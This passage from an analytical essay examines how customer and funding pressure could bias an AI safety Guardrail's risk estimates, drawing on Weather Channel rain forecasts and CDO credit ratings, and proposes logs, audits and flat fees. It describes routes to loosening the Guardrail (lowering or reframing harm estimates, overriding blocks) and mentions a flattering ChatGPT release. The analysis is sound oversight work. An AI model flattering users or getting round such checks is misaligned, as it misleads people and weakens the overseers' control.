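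Their model also shows the value of telling the user exactly how the chatbot selects facts. Without any warning, the user who thinks vaccines are dangerous multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 for each worrying fact. If she knows that the chatbot always mentions a worrying fact when it has one, she should multiply them by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. A reassuring fact now means that both facts were reassuring, so she should divide the odds by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. With these corrections, she moves towards the truth on average, although an unlucky run of facts can still mislead her.

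Even with precise disclosure, if the withheld answers had ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, the user could recover their average but not the answer to any particular question. Someone who sees the 70 released answers in a colleague's presentation may also never see the disclosure.

### When released answers become training data

Filtering doesn't affect the version of the Predictor that is already running, because its dataset is fixed. But it may bias a later version's dataset if that dataset includes records of what happened after release. Suppose users follow up only the 70 claims for which they received an answer, and report that about 44 of them, or 63%, turned out to be true. If nobody records the outcomes of the other 30, the next Predictor may learn that claims of this kind are true 63% of the time, when the real figure for all 100 is 50%.

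Self-fulfilling forecasts can have a similar effect. The records will correctly show that the company's product succeeded. But if they omit that shops stocked it because of a forecast of 0.70, a later Predictor may attribute the success to the product itself and overestimate how well similar products will do.

Developers can prevent much of this by recording every computed answer, including the withheld ones, along with what the Scaffold released and why. They should also follow up on a random sample of the claims whose answers they withheld.

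User approval can also affect the next version more directly. Suppose a team adjusts its filter until users are satisfied, then chooses the next checkpoint by how well it works with that filter. The team would end up choosing the checkpoint that produces the fewest unpopular refusals. That would be selecting the Predictor itself for approval, which the Scientist AI rules forbid. To avoid this, the team should choose the checkpoint by its computed answers alone, before connecting it to the Scaffold.

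## Forecasters paid by the people they serve

Developers who adjust a filter until customers are satisfied often do it because those customers pay them. Nobody sells a Predictor yet, but The Weather Channel and the large credit rating agencies have both sold model forecasts that their staff had changed. These cases are evidence about how far the people around a model will change its answers before publishing them, but not about what training would do to a neural network.

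### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the channel's stated chances of rain with hourly weather records from 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times.

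Same-day forecasts of the chance of rain averaged 23.2%, but rain fell 18.0% of the time, so the forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high. They were 8.6 points too high from April to September and 2.9 points too high in the cooler months. Next-day forecasts were 3.4 points too high. The error was mostly in the low forecasts, as near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

The channel's exaggeration of small chances of rain is well measured, but this study doesn't establish a motive for it. A popular explanation is that audiences resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. People who get soaked at a picnic blame the forecaster, but they hardly mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at the channel, suspect that its editing software causes the bias.

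The channel's forecasters set probabilities indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. It counted any chance up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent, so it could have left the forecast at 20% on a day that deserved 5%.

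We can check whether the audience explanation fits the numbers. Suppose annoyance grows with the square of the forecast's error, and viewers mind unexpected rain k times as much as unexpected sun. The forecast that annoys them least then satisfies

odds of rain in the forecast = k × true odds of rain

Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a k of about 4.3. With the same k, rain would have followed 70% forecasts only about 35% of the time, but Bickel and Kim found that forecasts in that range were accurate. So a general dislike of surprise rain doesn't fit the data. A narrower dislike might fit, if viewers take 5% as a promise of a dry day but already treat 40% as a warning. The summer peak is consistent with both explanations, because summer brings more picnics and more isolated thunderstorms. To separate the two, researchers would need the forecasts from before and after editing, and some record of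 what the channel told its staff.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim again blame the channel's "forecasting policies and tools" in a later conference paper, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, and give its avoidance of 50% as an example. Among the eight-day forecasts in the first study, the channel gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. This habit probably came from the computer guidance rather than a wish to seem decisive, because staff rarely edited forecasts so far ahead.

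The editing was also useful. Bickel and Kim credit the human forecasters with considerable skill, and the eight- and nine-day forecasts were less accurate than quoting the long-run frequency of rain. A Predictor's developers might likewise have good reasons to let staff correct its answers. But they should avoid the channel's order of work, in which an editor changes the wording first and a program then changes the probability to match. If the editor softens the wording, the released number can drift without anyone intending to please the reader.

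### Credit ratings above the model's answer

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and investors bought slices of them called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first, so the top one could earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans underneath were mediocre. A larger AAA tranche made the whole deal more valuable. The seller, not the investors, paid for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

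In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs using data from one of the top rating agencies. They compared the share of each deal that qualified as AAA under the agency's model with the share that actually got the rating. Their 2009 working paper of the same title reports that the actual share was larger in 84% of deals, and that on average the agency added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche, or about $60 million for a $500 million deal.

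The agency made the largest upward adjustments to deals that did badly in the model. For the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. For the fifth with the highest results, the agency approved about what the model allowed, 85.3%. Deals with larger upward adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

The agency also relaxed one of the model's inputs, its published limit on the probability that an AAA tranche would default. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs completed between January 1997 and March 2007 met that limit, and nearly all the others met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. Relaxing the limit had a smaller effect than the adjustments, adding about 2.7% of the deal to the AAA tranche.

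The model seems to have been ordinary. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. The model's AAA shares had a correlation of only 0.49 with the final AAA shares. Most of the shift in customers' favor happened after the calculation, the stage at which a Scientist AI's Scaffold operates.

### Was the agency pleasing its customers?

The banks had plenty of leverage over the rating agencies. A CDO's documents typically made particular ratings a condition of the sale, and a bank that disagreed with an agency could pay a small fee and try another. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions.

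Two innocent explanations don't seem to account fully for the adjustments. Agencies openly said that their committees considered things the model left out, such as insurance and the experience of the people managing the deal, but Griffin and Tang tested several of these and found that they didn't explain the adjustments. The committees may also have distrusted extreme results and pulled them towards the average. That would explain why they helped deals at the bottom, but if they had done this even-handedly, they would also have cut the AAA shares at the top, which they left alone.

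Honest error is another possible explanation. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) stresses that the agencies relied on simulations prone to model errors, and links 64% of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 to securities backed by home loans. Bad assumptions about housing would help explain why so many ratings failed together, but not why staff adjusted the model's results upward or why the deals with the largest adjustments did worst. The sample also wasn't limited to mortgages, since only 373 of the 916 CDOs were backed by asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage-related.

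Banks could also have obtained generous ratings from honest agencies by collecting several opinions and using the highest. If banks had only shopped for ratings this way, tranches that both Moody's and S&P rated AAA should have been safer than those with only one AAA rating. Griffin and colleagues found that the tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. Banks may have sought second ratings for deals that investors already doubted, but the result is hard to explain by shopping alone.

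There is little direct evidence of intent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million emails, and the president of S&P told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence of the company lowering its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the evidence of deliberate mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing emails. The size and direction of the adjustments are much better established than the motive, although customer pressure explains the pattern better than the alternatives.

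### What a Predictor's buyers would want

The Weather Channel overstated a risk and the rating agency understated one. If both were pleasing their customers, the direction of each error depended on which mistake those customers minded more.

A consumer service that earns money from subscriptions or advertising needs people to come back. That need can outweigh the doubts of expert staff, as it did when OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT that users returned to more often. The pressure to flatter would probably be weaker for a service that gave only probabilities, because people get little companionship from a number. But people who ask about their health, their investments or their novels might still prefer the service that gives more hopeful forecasts, and few will keep a record of whether those forecasts were accurate.

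A company that buys a Guardrail for its AI agents wants the agents to finish their work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would probably reject requests when it was unsure what counted as harm, so false alarms are likely. There are no sales to study yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The invented figures below are for an agent that proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would cause the designated harm.

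| | Honest estimates | Lowered estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 495 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Blocks the buyer sees | 585 | 159 |

With honest estimates, 85% of the blocks are false alarms, so the buyer has reason to complain. Lowering the estimates removes most of the blocks at once. It also lets 40 harmful actions through instead of 10, which the buyer may not notice for months.

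Some buyers will sensibly accept more risk to get more work done. A vendor can openly raise the Guardrail's threshold for them, which is what the threshold is for, without distorting the probability estimates. The vendor could get the same reduction in blocked actions by lowering the estimates, but would then be telling the buyer that the actions are safer than they are.

However, the bias would lead to fewer blocks only if it reduced the estimated rise in log-odds, because the Guardrail acts only on that rise. An optimistic error that lowers both log-odds equally changes nothing. In the toxin example, the answer would get through if the estimated chance of harm after release fell from 30% to 11%, or if the estimated chance without release rose from 5% to 15%. Either change would reduce the rise to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1. An operator who wants fewer blocks could therefore argue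 either that the action is safe or that the harm would happen anyway.

Even vendors who resist both arguments could end up supplying lenient Guardrails. Suppose three honest vendors' products differ by chance in their estimates of the rise in risk, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the buyer picks the product that blocks least, its estimates will be too low by about 0.42 on average. An action with a true rise of 1.2 would then get an estimate of 0.78 and pass.

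The pressure should be weakest where the buyer suffers the harm. A bank whose agent might send money to the wrong account has its own reasons to want accurate warnings. Bengio agreed with 80,000 Hours' suggestion that fields such as banking and the military would be natural places for early versions, and he expects reliability to become a selling point as companies use more agents. The CDOs are a less encouraging precedent where outsiders bear the losses, because the people who wanted the good ratings sold most of the risk to others.

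### Non-profit status

LawZero (2025) said at its launch that it was a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", pressures that it considers a risk to AI safety. Bengio told the Financial Times he doubts commercial labs such as OpenAI will stay true to their original missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

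LawZero has no shareholders who would profit if its Guardrail blocked fewer actions, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs money. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. When Canada and Germany announced their grant in September 2026, the ministers quoted by LawZero (2026) spoke of jobs, competitive industries and technological sovereignty as well as safety. LawZero announced in July that NVIDIA, which sells chips to the companies whose agents a Guardrail would restrain, had donated computing resources.

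It is now harder for LawZero to claim that it is insulated from government than from customers, though none of this shows that a funder has asked for a favourable forecast. LawZero could test for a bias by adapting the check on welcome claims, sorting the settled statements by what its funders would have liked to be true.

LawZero also needs companies to adopt its work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to build a proof of concept that would persuade companies to pay for larger systems. LawZero's non-profit status wouldn't protect a version that a commercial company trained and sold. If the plan succeeds, the Predictor could lose that protection just as it gains paying customers, unless LawZero's licence requires those companies to keep the training rules.

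Weather forecasting offers a little evidence on whether forecasters outside the market do better. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency, with those of the major media in Oklahoma City, and concluded that it wasn't clear who was best. This is weak evidence because the study looked at quality in general, not at whether forecasters were pleasing an audience, but it gives no reason to treat public ownership as a substitute for checking the forecasts.

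### Public calibration records

A public calibration record is possible only if someone saves the forecasts. No one archived The Weather Channel's forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to collect them every day for 14 months. A Predictor's developers could spare outsiders this work by sending each released probability to an independent archive before anyone knows the outcome.

Rain is well suited to such a record because each forecast can be checked within days. Even so, it is unclear whether the published results changed anything. A table in Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) covers California and Nevada from 2008 to 2010. In it, rain appears to have followed the channel's 20% forecasts 16% of the time. That is much closer to 20% than 5.5% is, but the table is limited to one region and averages forecasts made several days ahead, so it doesn't show that the same-day bias had shrunk.

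The CDOs' early AAA tranches had been as stable as AAA corporate bonds, but mass downgrades began in August 2007. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were intact.

A good record is weak evidence of accuracy when the predicted event is rare. The rating agency Fitch allowed an AAA tranche at most a 0.08% chance of default over seven years. If 916 deals each had that chance and were independent, we would expect fewer than one default among them. If the true risk were twice as high, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing none. Real deals were also exposed to the same housing market, so a long run without defaults was even weaker evidence that the ratings were accurate.

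Serious harms from AI agents should be rare too, which limits what a Guardrail's record can show. Some of its estimates, unlike rain forecasts, also can't be checked against outcomes. The Guardrail estimates the chance of harm with and without each action, but only one of these happens. If the action goes ahead, nobody learns whether the harm would have occurred anyway, and an operator could most easily argue for raising the estimate of that chance.

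Developers could fill part of the gap by running a random sample of blocked actions in a simulated environment. This would work for a command that might delete files, but much less well for a message that might persuade somebody to do something dangerous.

### Outside auditors and second opinions

The investigation of the rating agencies suggests that an auditor should compare the answers a Predictor computes with the answers it releases. Officials who searched millions of emails for signs of misconduct found little. Griffin and Tang, without reading anyone's messages, compared the model's answers with the published ratings and found that the published ratings were consistently higher. A log of a Predictor's computed and released answers would allow the same check, provided that it included each estimate behind a Guardrail decision.

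The auditor must also check the standard used to judge the answers. An agency that compared its AAA ratings only with the default limit it was using would have found them acceptable, because that limit was the one for AA. A Guardrail's auditor should therefore compare the threshold in the running code with the one in the contract. These checks wouldn't reveal how the developers chose the checkpoint, so the auditor would also need records from training.

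A second opinion is worth less if the same customer pays for both. Investors paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, although AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with only one. An AI company that hires both the Guardrail's vendor and its auditor could create the same false reassurance. It would help if a regulator or an insurer chose the auditor, but the audited company might still decide which records the auditor sees.

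Governments can add disclosure rules and legal liability. *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) describes how the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for tighter regulation of the agencies and more disclosure by them, and proposed to make them liable for erroneous ratings. Liability could correct a Guardrail vendor's incentive to understate risk. But if courts punish missed harms and nobody can sue over a false alarm, liability could give the vendor an incentive to overstate risk, as the popular story says weather forecasters have.

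### Payment that doesn't depend on the answer

A Guardrail vendor could charge a flat fee, so that it earned the same whether it blocked or allowed an action. The best evidence for separating pay from verdicts comes from inside a rating agency. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions made by the agency's ratings division, which assessed new deals, with those made by its surveillance department, which monitored the deals afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives.

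The ratings division made the more favourable assumptions. Changes in the underlying loans didn't explain the difference, nor did the time between the two reports or the market's collapse in 2007. Deals given especially favourable assumptions by the ratings division were more likely to be downgraded later. This supports the idea that people in one organisation with access to the same expertise judge risk differently when they have different incentives to be generous. But the departments also did different jobs, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

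A flat fee doesn't remove the threat of cancellation. The Weather Channel didn't earn more for predicting rain on a particular day, but its viewers could change the channel. A Guardrail's buyer can wait until the contract ends and switch to a more lenient product. Longer contracts would weaken this threat, but would also tie buyers to a Guardrail that might really be bad.

The AI company's insurer could instead choose and pay for the Guardrail. The insurer would lose money on harms the Guardrail missed, and might lose the company's business if false alarms made the agent useless, so it would have a reason to care about both kinds of error. It would have no such reason to care about harms the policy didn't cover.

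Somebody must act on the estimates, no matter who pays for them. The rating agency seems to have ignored useful warnings from its surveillance department. An AI company could likewise ignore an accurate Guardrail by letting its sales or product managers release blocked actions. The contract should specify who may release them, and the log should record each override alongside the Guardrail's probability.
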